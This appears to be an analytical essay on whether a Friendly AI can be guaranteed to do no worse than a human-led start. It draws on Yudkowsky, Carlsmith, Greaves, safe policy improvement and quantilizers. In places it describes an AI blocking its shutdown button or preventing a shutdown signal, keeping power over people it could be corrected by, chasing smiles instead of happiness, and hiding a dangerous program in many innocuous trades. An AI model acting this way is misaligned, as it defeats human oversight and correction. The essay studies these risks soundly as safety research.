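If Daniel triples his concern first, the weight he gives animals rises to 0.3, and he still cares about them after he makes his values coherent. If he makes his values coherent first, he stops caring about animals, so he has no concern for them left to triple. His final values therefore depend on the order in which he makes the two improvements, and he may be satisfied with the result either way.

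Daniel's advisers could have a similar effect. Suppose he begins with one adviser from each of two schools of ethics. Whenever he wants another, he asks one of his existing advisers, picked at random, who recommends somebody from their own school. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. As the group grows, each school's share gradually stops changing, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. A second run would probably settle on a different share, though someone who saw only one run might think the stable balance of opinion meant Daniel had discovered something.

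*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) raises this problem for the theory that what matters for a person is whatever an ideal version of them would care about. The theory would be easy to apply to an AI whose code contained the goal of making paperclips, since its designers could increase its knowledge without changing the goal. But people's values are tangled up with their beliefs and habits of thought, so there is no obvious component to hold fixed while everything else improves.

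Ruling out lies and brain damage would not be enough to pick out the right path. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false claims but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knew this might consider the book brainwashing before reading it and a revelation afterward. He also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines for reasons no ordinary human could follow. The present Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies. His enlarged self could have seen something precious or gone badly wrong, and it isn't clear that there is a fact about which.

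Daniel could choose his own procedure for improving himself, but his choice might depend on what he had recently read or even what he ate for breakfast. Asking him afterward whether he chose well is no more reliable because, as Carlsmith points out, a procedure that brainwashes someone can also make them approve of it.

### Whether reflection would converge

Perhaps none of this matters much, because most routes lead to nearly the same outcome. The order in which an ideal reasoner learns facts makes no difference, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by some factor, and the product is the same in any order. If Daniel's possible selves differ mainly because they know different things, they should become more alike as they learn.

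Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, but adds that different versions of him may broadly agree even if they don't fully converge. Hardly any plausible version would want to torture cats or spend the universe's resources on eating bricks. An upload like Daniel could also guard against results that depend on the order in which he changes himself. He could send a hundred copies down different routes, let them compare notes, and make only the changes that nearly all of them approved.

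These precautions would help, but the argument from evidence works much better for beliefs than for values. Carlsmith suggests that if we can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts we have, we may not be able to with all of them either. Both versions of Daniel could know everything about animals and still disagree about how much they matter. The broad agreement he expects would support a claim such as "Daniel would not have exterminated humanity", but not the claim that Daniel's outcome would have been worth at most 65, which is the kind of claim a close comparison needs.

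The hope of convergence also creates a problem for the criterion, which Yudkowsky meant for cases where convergence is incomplete. If moral reflection did converge completely, a sound AI and a sound upload would reach the same answer and differ only in their risk of failure. If it doesn't, the upload's answer depends on the route he takes, so the comparison of solutions matters most in the cases where the human solution is least definite.

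### An outcome worth 40 or 90

Suppose Daniel's values would have settled in one of two ways, one leading to an outcome worth 40 and the other to one worth 90. The AI's outcome is certain to be worth 65. If nothing determines which way his values would have settled, there is no fact about whether the AI did 25 points better or 25 points worse than he would have.

There may still be a probability *p* that he would have reached 90. The expected value of the human start is then

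40(1 − *p*) + 90*p* = 40 + 50*p*.

If *p* is 0.5, the human start has an expected value of 65, the same as the AI's. But nobody has ever made an upload or watched a hundred of them improve themselves, so 0.5 would be a guess. If the programmers can say only that *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the human start's expected value lies between 55 and 75. The AI's 65 is in the middle of that range, so the programmers can't tell which start is better.

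### Cluelessness about the long run

A figure such as 40 or 90 has to cover everything the choice affects, for as long as anyone exists to be affected. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we know almost nothing about such effects, even for everyday acts, a condition known as cluelessness.

Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that small effects neither die away nor cancel out. They can last because a short delay in somebody's journey can change which child is conceived, and then everything that child does. To see why they don't cancel, suppose a choice has 10,000 unseen effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one point. The total will typically be about 80 points above or below zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. If the choice also has a visible benefit of 10 points, it is only about 54% likely to turn out better overall.

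This matters less for expected value. If each unseen effect is as likely to follow from one option as from the other, they add nothing to the expected difference, and the visible 10 points determine which option is better. Lenman objected that such reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If a book's cover has one unknown colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while listing ten colours gives it a tenth.

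Greaves thinks this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. We rely on something like the principle whenever we judge an unfamiliar coin or interpret a medical trial. It also seems safe when each way one choice might turn out has an exact counterpart for the other choice. A launch on Tuesday might somehow lead to a dictator in the next century, but so might a launch on Wednesday, and nobody has a reason to think either more likely.

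She is more worried about cases where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out mosquito nets. Saving children from malaria affects the size of the population for generations. Serious arguments suggest that a larger population would do good, and others that it would do harm. These arguments are not symmetrical, so indifference gives no answer. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) disputes her distinction between these cases and the simpler ones, and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

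The choice between an AI and a human start has the same structure as the mosquito net case. The arguments about badly chosen goals in an AI and about corruption in an upload concern different mechanisms and rest on different evidence, so we can't treat them as equally strong just because we don't know which is stronger.

For such cases, Greaves explores the idea that a rational person should hold a set of probabilities, here the range from 0.3 to 0.7, that includes every one the evidence fails to rule out. A sceptic would tell the programmers to choose a single best estimate, and Greaves allows that the sceptic may be right. But with the same evidence, a team that chose 0.45 would prefer the AI and one that chose 0.55 would prefer the upload, so it would be strange to call either verdict a guarantee.

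### Comparing expected values

Hájek recommends judging acts by their expected value rather than by what would have happened. He imagines a psychopath who might connect a doomsday device to a coin, so that heads destroys the world. It isn't true that billions would die if he did this, since the coin might land tails. If we judge the act only by what would happen, we therefore miss how wrong it is. Judged by expected value, it is clearly wrong, because it has a one-in-two chance of destroying the world.

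Probabilities also avoid the earlier problems with untaken paths. The chance of heads if somebody tosses a coin is one half even if nobody ever tosses it, and it hardly depends on how they toss it. Similarly, there might be a definite chance that an upload with Daniel's character would settle well, although there is no fact about how he would have settled.

On this approach, the guarantee becomes a claim that the AI is at least as good a bet as any human start. The advice to programmers stays the same, but the result is no longer guaranteed. People living in a world worth 65 could accept that the launch was justified and still wonder whether they had missed a world worth 90.

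Whether the guarantee can be shown to hold also depends on what the programmers mean by probability. If they mean real chances in the world, the AI might satisfy the guarantee without anyone being able to show it. If they mean their own estimates, they can show it easily, but the result is only as reliable as those estimates.

### Comparing whole distributions

An average can hide a great deal, so programmers could compare the full range of possible outcomes instead. The AI passes if, for every level *v*,

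P(*V*(AI) ≥ *v*) ≥ P(*V*(*h*) ≥ *v*).

In words, whatever standard we set for a good enough outcome, the AI is at least as likely as the human start to meet it. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. It is close to the rule that favoured the human start in the earlier puzzle about an extra year of life.

An AI that passes has at least as high an expected value and no greater risk of failure, wherever the line for failure is drawn. People need to agree only on the order of the outcomes, not on how much better 90 is than 65. This keeps more of the original guarantee than comparing averages does, but the AI could still do worse than a particular person would have done.

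The AI worth exactly 65 fails this test because it has no chance of reaching 90, even though it is certain to reach 65 and the human start may not. At even odds, someone who dislikes risk would choose the AI, while someone who wants a chance at the best outcome would choose Daniel. A purely cautious AI cannot pass if the human start has even a small chance of a superb result.

### Requiring a win under every probability

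Neither comparison accounts for the programmers' uncertainty about *p* itself. To account for it, the programmers could require the AI's expected value to be at least as high as the human start's for every value of *p* they can't rule out. Against Daniel, the AI then needs to be worth at least 75. The next table compares four possible AIs with a human start that leads to an outcome worth 40 or 90.

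| The AI's outcome | Expected value, even odds | Whole distribution, even odds | Expected value, every *p* from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 for certain | Ties | Fails | Fails |
| 76 for certain | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 45 or 95, equally likely | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 45 (30%) or 95 (70%) | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Even the last AI has a 30% chance of producing an outcome worth 45, when a person might have achieved 90, so people could still end up worse off through bad luck. The requirement does protect them from a mistake about the odds, which is valuable when the odds are this hard to know.

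The result depends on how wide the range is. If the highest admissible probability is *p*ₘₐₓ, an AI whose outcome is certain must be worth at least 40 + 50*p*ₘₐₓ. If the programmers can rule nothing out, *p*ₘₐₓ is 1 and the AI has to be worth 90, as much as the best thing Daniel might have done. That is almost as demanding as the state-by-state reading. Programmers eager to launch would also have a motive to claim they knew more about uploads than they did.

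A human start would fail the same test against an AI worth 65, because the human start's expected value could be as low as 55. Greaves describes two rules for such a deadlock. A liberal rule forbids an option only if some alternative is better under every admissible probability, so the programmers may choose either start. A restrictive rule forbids an option if some alternative is better under at least one admissible probability, so it rules out both starts, even though the programmers have to do something, if only wait. If only the AI has to pass the test, the burden of proof falls on the people who want to launch it. This seems reasonable when they can't undo the launch, but handing absolute power to an upload would be just as hard to undo.

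The test is easier to pass when the same unknown affects both sides. Suppose instead that *p* is the chance that rival projects stay peaceful, which would help any leader. The human start is worth 40 + 50*p* as before, and the AI is worth 45 + 50*p*. Their ranges, 55 to 75 and 60 to 80, overlap heavily, but the AI is 5 points better at every value of *p*. Greaves makes the general point that we can know which of two acts has the higher expected value without being able to estimate either value. Programmers may therefore have a better chance of showing that an AI would improve on a human start than of showing how good either would be.

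## The argument that a Friendly AI could always do what a human would do

The programmers may not need to know how well a human start would go. If the AI could do whatever a person would have done, it could match that person even if nobody could say what the result would be worth. This is the copying argument, and it has three premises:

- The AI can work out what a given person would decide.
- It can carry out that decision, or give the person the power to do so.
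- It does something else only when that would be better.

A chess player who always knew which move a grandmaster would make, and played a different one only when it was better, would never do worse than the grandmaster. According to the argument, the AI is in the same position relative to everyone in the comparison class.

### Where the argument comes from

Most parts of this argument appear in Yudkowsky's 2001 text, though he did not set it out in this form. He claimed that a Friendly AI would have "all the structure of a human philosopher" and that, with enough moral knowledge, it could correctly handle any moral problem a human could. If its own principles gave no answer, it should "make the same decision your human programmers would make", or the decision that a person free of moral and factual errors would ask it to make.

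He also said that an AI should depart from a plan only if it finds a specific reason to think the change is an improvement. If a stray letter turns "friendly" into "frqendly" while the AI is typing, it can check whether the new spelling happens to be better, but unless it finds such a reason, it should delete the *q* and carry on.

He expected any departures from what a human would do to be improvements, because the AI would lack the human habits of selfishness and rationalisation. He thought the AI would notice when a line of reasoning could justify anything, and discard it.

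Yudkowsky described the claim about moral problems as recent and very tentative, and said he would not be surprised if it needed correction. By late 2013 he had rejected the whole text. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of a meeting between Yudkowsky, his colleague Luke Muehlhauser and three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In it, Yudkowsky says he discarded about ten theories before reaching the 2001 one, which was also "crap", though better than the proposals he saw other people making.

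### How much copying could prove

Even if all three premises are true, the argument does not support the state-by-state reading. In the earlier example, bold A did best against hostile rivals, and careful B did best when the main danger was the leader's own mistakes. The AI can copy either leader, but it cannot copy A in one state and B in the other unless it knows which state it is in. If it replaces A's plan with its own, which is worth 70 in both states, the expected value rises from 60 to 70, but the result is 30 points worse if the rivals are hostile. "Better" in the last premise therefore has to mean "higher in expected value", and the argument supports the expected-value reading at most.

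Copying does avoid one difficulty, though, which is that there may be no fact about whether Daniel, the upload who improves himself, would have ended up with an outcome worth 40 or 90. An AI that went through the same choices with the same chances at each point would have the same odds of 40 and 90, so it would match his prospects even without a particular result to match.

### Predicting the person

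Small errors in a model of a person add up. If the AI predicts each decision with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of getting a hundred decisions right. Most of those errors would be harmless, but a few of the decisions facing a leader with absolute power would determine everything that followed. Those decisions are also the hardest to predict, because nobody has ever watched a person make them.

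The AI also has to know whether to use its prediction of what a person would do with power or of what they would ask an AI to do. These can be very different, as they were for the Swiss students. An AI that copied the students' stated standard would have done better than the students themselves, which is the best case for the copying argument. But the standard people state depends on how the question is worded. Suppose Daniel would mistakenly approve a terrible plan under 1% of the descriptions of it. An AI that tried 500 independent descriptions on its model of him would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that he would approve.

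Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagreed about how much an AI would learn about people's real wishes by learning to predict them. Yudkowsky argued that an accurate predictor needs a concept of "what people will agree to", which must include all the ways of fooling them. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. An AI trying to manipulate them would need to know this, but it would have no reason to work out what they would want without this bias. Steinhardt thought a person's actual desires would probably be one of perhaps a thousand concepts in the AI's model, although the AI might not treat that concept as special. On either view, the AI could predict people very well and still not know which of its predictions to copy.

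A sufficiently detailed model of a person may be a person. If the AI tests each of its 500 descriptions on a full emulation of Daniel, it may create and delete 500 people who each believe they are him. That would be a harm that the human start did not involve, even if the outcome were good for everyone else. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to predict people without modelling every neuron, which might avoid the problem, but nobody knows how detailed a model must be to be conscious.

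Paul Christiano's 2012 formalisation of "indirect normativity" defines an AI's goal as whatever a person would write down after a very long time in a simulated room with a powerful computer. The AI can use the person's judgment without running the simulation by acting on its best estimate of the answer, much as a mathematician can have good reasons to believe an unproved conjecture. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky describes a version in which the person thinks for a hundred years, and objects that Christiano had "asked the wrong fundamental question". Steinhardt replies that Christiano never presented it as a complete solution. The difficulty for the copying argument is that the AI's estimate of the person's answer can be wrong.

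### Handing over power

A superintelligence could give any order that a person could, but the results may depend on who gives it. Voters might accept painful terms from a leader they had elected but riot if a machine imposed the same terms. In that case, the AI would have to hand over power before its launch changed how everyone else behaved.

A Friendly AI would also need to be willing to do what a human would do. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky described an AI that is trying to build the highest possible stack of red blocks. If somebody reaches for its shutdown button, the AI has a reason to block them, because the stack will be lower if it stops working. Steinhardt suggested adding a rule that the AI must shut down whenever a signal arrives. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could obey the rule and still prevent anyone from sending the signal, and Steinhardt agreed. Yudkowsky said he did not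 know how to solve the problem.

An AI that cares about people has a similar reason to keep power if it thinks it will use that power better than they would. The copying argument implies that the AI should keep power if it is right, but if it is wrong, it has left the people who could have corrected it unable to do so.

### Who decides what is better

A beginner who knows the grandmaster's move may see another that looks stronger, play it and lose his queen. He would do better to copy every time. The AI can likewise apply the last premise only by its own estimates. Writing *V̂* for the AI's estimate of an outcome's value, the most that it can ensure is

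*V̂*(AI) ≥ *V̂*(*h*),

while the criterion requires *V*(AI) ≥ *V*(*h*).

An AI that cares only about paperclips could satisfy the first inequality. It could work out exactly what a person would do, be able to do it, and choose a different plan only when that would produce more paperclips. By its own ranking, it would never do worse than a human start. The copying argument therefore can't help show that an AI is Friendly, because it assumes that the AI already has the right ranking. I think this is the most serious objection to the argument.

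Wrong values are also harder to detect than wrong beliefs. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky explains that with beliefs "reality bites back". If an AI believes that objects fall upward, its predictions fail and the rest of the system can find the fault. If a tenth of its values are wrong, no prediction fails, so the rest of the system has no evidence against them. In his example, programmers have watched an AI make people happy 10,000 times without realizing that it was after smiles, which it could get only by making people happy. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it does that instead, even though it has always understood the difference between smiles and happiness.

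An AI that never deviated from the human's decision would avoid this problem, and some formal designs only imitate or defer to a person. But such an AI would also copy the person's mistakes, including any abuse of power.

### The optimiser's curse

An AI with exactly the right values still has to estimate the results of its plans. Suppose it knows that a person's plan is worth 1, and compares it with 1,000 alternatives that are all really worth 0. Each estimate of an alternative has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The AI picks the alternative with the highest estimate, which is about 3.2 on average. It therefore gives up a plan worth 1 for one worth 0, expecting to gain about 2.2.

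Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value tends to select one that has been overestimated, even if no single estimate is biased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. If the AI's estimate of the person's plan is as noisy as its estimates of the others, it keeps that plan only about one time in sixty.

Considering more options makes the curse worse. The best of 10 worthless options scores about 1.5, and the best of a million about 4.9. A person who considered only 10 alternatives would keep the good plan 18% of the time, while an AI that considered 1,000 with the same accuracy would almost never keep it. A superintelligence should make smaller errors. If their standard deviation were 0.25, the best of the 1,000 would score about 0.8, and the AI would keep the good plan 97% of the time. The outcome therefore depends on whether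 the AI's accuracy improves fast enough to make up for the larger number of plans it considers.

The standard remedy is to distrust high scores in proportion to how noisy they are. If the real values of the options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of *τ*, and the errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, the AI should multiply each score by

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

With 1,000 alternatives and *σ* = 1, this gives the following results.

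| Real variation among options (*τ*) | Best raw score | Corrected score | Against a human plan worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 | Keep the human plan |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.7 | Keep the human plan |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | Depart from it |

In the last row, the AI actually gains by departing from the human plan, because some of the alternatives are much better. An AI that makes this correction properly will, on average, depart only when it should.

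But to make the correction, the AI has to know how large its errors are. In the middle row, an AI that thought its errors were half their real size would correct the best score to 1.8 instead of 0.7. It would then abandon the human plan and lose 0.3 on average. An AI can learn the size of its factual errors by checking old predictions, but it has no such record for errors in its values. Errors in its values are also unlikely to be independent. If it slightly overvalues smiles, it will overrate every plan that produces a lot of them, and a wide search will find the plan whose score the mistake inflates most.

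A cruder precaution is to depart from what a human would do only when the alternative scores higher by a wide margin. In the original example, if the AI required an advantage of 4 points, the chance that any of the 1,000 worthless plans would qualify would be about 0.03%. The 2001 text gives a good everyday example of such a rule. Someone who always leaves for the airport half an hour early will usually waste the time, but they can't foresee every delay, and missing a flight is far worse than waiting. However, a wide margin also makes the AI pass up real improvements, such as most of those in the last row of the table.

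### Choosing for people

Even if the AI copies a human decision perfectly and the resulting world is physically identical, the outcome might still be worse. A woman who would have chosen to study medicine may reasonably resent parents who foresaw this and enrolled her without asking, even though she ends up in the same job.

Cortese (2014) argues in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* that even if a predictable and stable Friendly AI were feasible, it would be wrong to create any agent that "decides the fate of humanity for them", because people's deepest wish is to determine the conditions of their own lives. A more modest version of this argument would count self-determination as part of an outcome's value. If a human plan is worth 60 points, and 5 of those come from people having chosen it themselves, the same plan chosen by the AI is worth only 55. To do no worse, the AI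 would have to improve the plan by at least 5 points.

How much this matters depends on the human start. If one upload takes absolute power, everybody else has as little say as they would under the AI, so at most one person loses self-determination when the AI does what the upload would have done. If an elected assembly would have led, billions of people lose some self-determination. The AI could return many decisions to them, and Yudkowsky expected it to let individuals settle questions such as whether to remain biological. They would still be choosing within limits the AI had set.

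Cortese also thinks it wrong to tie an AI to values it did not form for itself. He proposes that AI and humanity grow more intelligent together, so that nobody is ever superintelligent compared with anyone else. Before each round of self-improvement, the AI would devise a test of whether people were as intelligent as it was about to become, and would enhance their brains until they passed.

The proposal conflicts with its own principle, because some people would refuse enhancement and the AI would have to override them or accept the inequality the proposal was meant to prevent. The proposal would also be slow to carry out. Cortese points out that an AI can rewrite its own software easily, while people whose brains changed too quickly might lose the continuity that makes them the same person. A rival AI that did not wait for anyone would soon be far ahead. These problems do not defeat his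 objection to the copying argument, because an AI can owe people a say in their future even if his way of giving them one would not work.

### Near misses

An AI that departs from the human plan by mistake could produce something much worse than extinction. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have no use for people and would presumably kill them. One with almost the right values might keep people alive and conscious but care too little about whether they suffered.

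Yudkowsky usually argued that value is fragile, so an AI with 90% of human values would achieve far less than 90% of what we care about. Muehlhauser's example was an AI that gets everything right except consciousness and creates a future worth nothing. But he also thought some mistakes might be worse than that. At the 2013 meeting he asked how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around Friendly ones in the space of possible designs, and how much extra work it would take to get past them. He didn't expect anyone to answer this through philosophy alone, but hoped that trying to design such systems would help.

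The same worry had come up in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about Karnofsky's claim that even a carefully checked Friendly AI would probably be a disaster. One participant suggested that work on Friendliness makes extinction less likely but a partly Friendly AI more likely. Another replied that only quite specific mistakes would produce a world worse than an empty one, and asked why anyone should expect people aiming at Friendliness to make them more often. A third answered that the easiest way to build an evil AI is to try to build a Friendly one and "get the sign of something wrong".

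Something like this happened on a small scale in 2019, when researchers at OpenAI were training a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people would rate highly. A bug reversed the sign of the reward while they slept. By the time training finished, the model was writing sexually explicit text, which the researchers had told raters to score very low. It could do this so reliably only because its training included a good measure of what people disliked. The copying argument requires an AI that knows people's wishes in great detail, and that knowledge would make a reversed sign much more dangerous.

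Brian Tomasik, an essayist who gives priority to preventing suffering, has argued that a slightly misaligned AI could cause far more of it than one whose goals had nothing to do with ours. Whether this is a reason to stop trying depends on the odds. Let success be worth 100, extinction 0 and a near miss −*L*. If work on Friendliness raises the chance of success by Δ*s* and the chance of a near miss by Δ*m*, it is worthwhile when

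100 · Δ*s* > *L* · Δ*m*.

If the work adds 29 percentage points to the chance of success and 2 to the chance of a near miss, it is a mistake only if a near miss is worse than −1,450. If it adds only 2 points to each, it is a mistake if a near miss is worse than −100. These figures are invented, and people who think suffering matters much more than happiness will accept very large values of *L*.

An indifferent AI also might not leave an empty world. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that it would rerun simulations of human history to learn what kinds of aliens it might meet, which could create a great many suffering minds. Yudkowsky thought most designs would kill everyone "quietly, neatly, and cleanly". Another participant worried that a nearly Friendly AI would probably protect its goals, including the faulty ones, against change, whereas a messier system might drift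 or respond to outside pressure.

In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted AI to be designed so that, if its moral reasoning collapsed completely, it would find nothing desirable and shut down in an orderly way. That would protect people from an AI that detected that its moral reasoning had failed, but not from an AI with one reversed value, which would find no reason to stop.

A human start can also end in a near miss, because people already care about other people, and some care about seeing them suffer. Rule by the earlier despot who turned out to be a sadist was worth −100, well below extinction. An AI that copied him faithfully would do no worse than he did, but it would still make the world worse than an empty one.

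## Mathematical guarantees measured against a human baseline

No theorem supports the copying argument, but statisticians and computer scientists have proved several similar results, in which a new treatment or program does no worse, or not much worse, than what it replaces. Their assumptions are exact, so we can check which ones a seed AI would satisfy.

### Non-inferiority trials

The simplest model comes from medicine. A company may want to show only that its new drug works about as well as an existing one, perhaps because the new drug is cheaper or easier to take. The US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) gives guidance on trials of this kind. Companies usually run them when they cannot run a trial designed to show superiority, such as a comparison with a placebo.

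The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, recommends that researchers set a margin in the trial's protocol. After the trial, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true difference between the drugs, and the whole interval must lie on the right side of the margin. The researchers must justify the margin on clinical and statistical grounds, because no single rule suits every disease.

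Suppose the old drug cures 80% of 1,000 patients, the new one cures 79% of another 1,000, and the margin is 5 percentage points. The interval runs from 4.5 points worse to 2.5 points better, so the new drug passes. With the same cure rates but only 200 patients in each group, the interval runs from 8.9 points worse to 6.9 points better, and the drug fails. The smaller trial gives no stronger evidence that the new drug is worse, but it can't rule out that the drug is more than 5 points worse.

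A trial with a smaller margin needs far more patients. If both drugs really cure 80%, a trial needs about 1,300 patients in each group for a 90% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points. It needs 34,000 with a margin of 1 point, and 3.4 million with a margin of 0.1 points. With no margin at all, an equally good drug passes only 2.5% of the time, however large the trial is. If programmers demanded this kind of evidence for "at least as good" and allowed no margin, an AI exactly as good as a human start would almost always fail.

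Margins also add up, since a third drug that passes against the second can be another 5 points worse, and so on. If the original drug hardly works, a new one can pass and hardly work either, just as an AI can match a human start that was likely to go badly.

### Testing a new policy on old records

A drug trial exposes patients to the new drug, but programmers sometimes want a guarantee before they use a new program. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards. It follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its performance is its expected total reward. Suppose a company's staff have spent years choosing which advertisements to show, and a program produces a different policy. The company has records of what the staff did and how customers responded, but no records of the new policy in use.

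*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm for this problem. The user chooses a performance floor and a probability *δ*, and the algorithm returns a policy that falls below the floor with probability at most *δ*. If the floor is the staff's average performance, this guarantee is close to the expected-value reading of the criterion.

The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to find one promising policy and the rest to test it. If a cautious estimate of the policy's performance is above the floor, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the staff carry on as before. The algorithm tests only one policy because each extra test adds another chance that a bad policy will pass by luck. If the company tested 100 bad policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 99.4%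 of the time.

To judge the new policy from the old one's records, the algorithm gives each record a weight, which is how many times likelier the new policy was to produce it. If the staff chose an action half the time and the new policy would choose it 90% of the time, the weight is 1.8. Over a sequence of decisions the weights multiply:

*w* = ∏ *π*_new(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) / *π*_old(*aₜ* | *sₜ*),

where *π*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) is the probability of taking action *aₜ* in situation *sₜ*. Twenty such decisions have a combined weight of about 127,000. The new policy would produce that exact sequence 12% of the time, but the staff would have produced it only about once in a million records. The company may therefore have no record of something the new policy would do all the time.

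Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the cautious estimate. The strictest adds no false assumptions but is so cautious that it made no errors in 100,000 simulated trials, when a 5% error rate would have been acceptable. The other two use common statistical shortcuts and need less data, but their error rate can exceed *δ*. All three assume that customers will respond in future as they did in the past, and the guarantee is only approximate if that is not exactly true.

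A seed AI would change its own policy many times, and the risk of error would accumulate. The original paper set too low a limit on this cumulative risk. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the limit to *kδ* for the chance of accepting a policy below the floor over *k* rounds. At *δ* = 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. To keep the total below 5% over a thousand rewrites, each round would need a *δ* of 0.005%, and therefore much more data. Thomas adds that the true risk may be lower than the limit.

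A program can get more from the same records by declining some decisions. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), the algorithm leaves doubtful cases to the existing policy and then tests the combined policy against the existing one. Its error rate stayed at or below 5% in more than 2,000 simulated runs.

### Copying people where the data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out that methods based on weighting need exponentially more data as the sequence of decisions gets longer. Their method instead builds a model of the world from the records. It assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The program counts how often each action appears in the records for each state, and copies the old policy where the count is below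 a threshold.

For example, suppose a nurse treats a condition with drug A 60% of the time, drug B 30% and drug C 10%, and only A and B have enough records. The program has to keep C at 10%, but it can move the other 90% to whichever of A and B looks better.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

performance(new) ≥ performance(old) − *ζ*.

The slack *ζ* works like the margin in a drug trial, and a small one is expensive. Their proof extends an earlier theorem, which requires the number of records for every action in every state to be at least

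*N* = 8*V*² / (*ζ*²(1 − *γ*)²) · ln(2*SA*·2^*S* / *δ*).

Here *S* is the number of states, *A* is the number of actions, *V* is the largest possible total reward, and 1/(1 − *γ*) is roughly how many steps ahead the program plans. If a program plans 20 steps ahead on a board of 25 squares with four possible moves, *ζ* is a tenth of *V*, and *δ* is 5%, it needs about 8 million records of each move on each square.

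The newer method does not need many records of every move, because it copies the old policy where records are scarce. Laroche and colleagues tested it 100,000 times on a board of this size and on randomly generated worlds. It beat the existing algorithms both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. A looser variant can take a poorly recorded action less often than the old policy did, but not more often. It did even better in the worst runs although it has no such guarantee, so a method can evidently be safe in practice for reasons its theorem does not cover.

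People usually can't write down their own policy, so a program may have to estimate it from records of their behavior. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, prove that a guarantee against the true human policy is still possible in this case. More recent work also allows a loss of *ζ* and a failure rate of *δ*, as in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025). *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the data needed for each state and action as "substantial" and notes that the new policy may not be an improvement because of the allowed loss.

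### Quantilizers

In all these methods, the reward measures everything that matters. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, wanted to limit the damage when an AI's measure of success leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal, the quantilizer. A quantilizer starts with the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks them by expected usefulness, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random according to the original weights.

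Let *D(a)* be the probability that the person takes action *a*, and *Q(a)* the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer spreads all its probability over a fraction *q* of the person's, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely:

*Q(a)* ≤ *D(a)*/*q*.

Now let *c(a)* be the harm an action does that the AI's measure ignores, where *c(a)* is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c(a)* and adding up over all actions gives

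*E_Q*[*c*] ≤ *E_D*[*c*]/*q*.

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the person's. If a person's actions have an expected harm of 0.001 and *q* is 0.01, the limit is 0.1. The programmers don't need to know what the harm is, only how much of it a person would cause. The limit equals the person's own harm only when *q* is 1, and the AI then draws its action at random from what the person might do. At any smaller *q*, the theorem allows the AI to do worse than the person.

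The next table compares this limit with the benefit of being selective, assuming that the usefulness of human actions follows a bell curve.

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Average usefulness, in standard deviations above a typical human action | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 |

Each further step adds less usefulness and multiplies the limit by ten. If the harm is the chance of a catastrophe, the limit in the last row offers no protection.

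The actual harm reaches the limit only if every harmful action is in the top fraction. If harmful actions are no more common there than elsewhere, the quantilizer does no more harm than the person. But a faulty measure may well rank harmful actions highly, as in the earlier example of the AI whose goal was smiling faces.

According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers do badly when they act repeatedly. Three separate decisions at *q* = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions a thousand times as likely as it would be for a person. For example, an AI that buys or sells one share every minute could make a million trades that each look ordinary but together encode a dangerous program for another machine to run. Choosing the whole plan in one step would limit the increase in likelihood to a factor of 1/*q*, but the AI would then need the probability that a person would follow each possible plan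 from beginning to end.

The theorem also covers only harm. *When to use quantilization* describes the original setting as one where whatever the AI's measure leaves out can only make things worse. Suppose an ordinary human plan does 50 points of unmeasured harm and 60 points of unmeasured good, for a net gain of 10. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could do up to 500 points of harm, and the theorem does not guarantee any of the good.

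### Agents that ask for help

A quantilizer needs to know in advance how a person would act. An AI could instead learn while it acts and ask a person when it is unsure.

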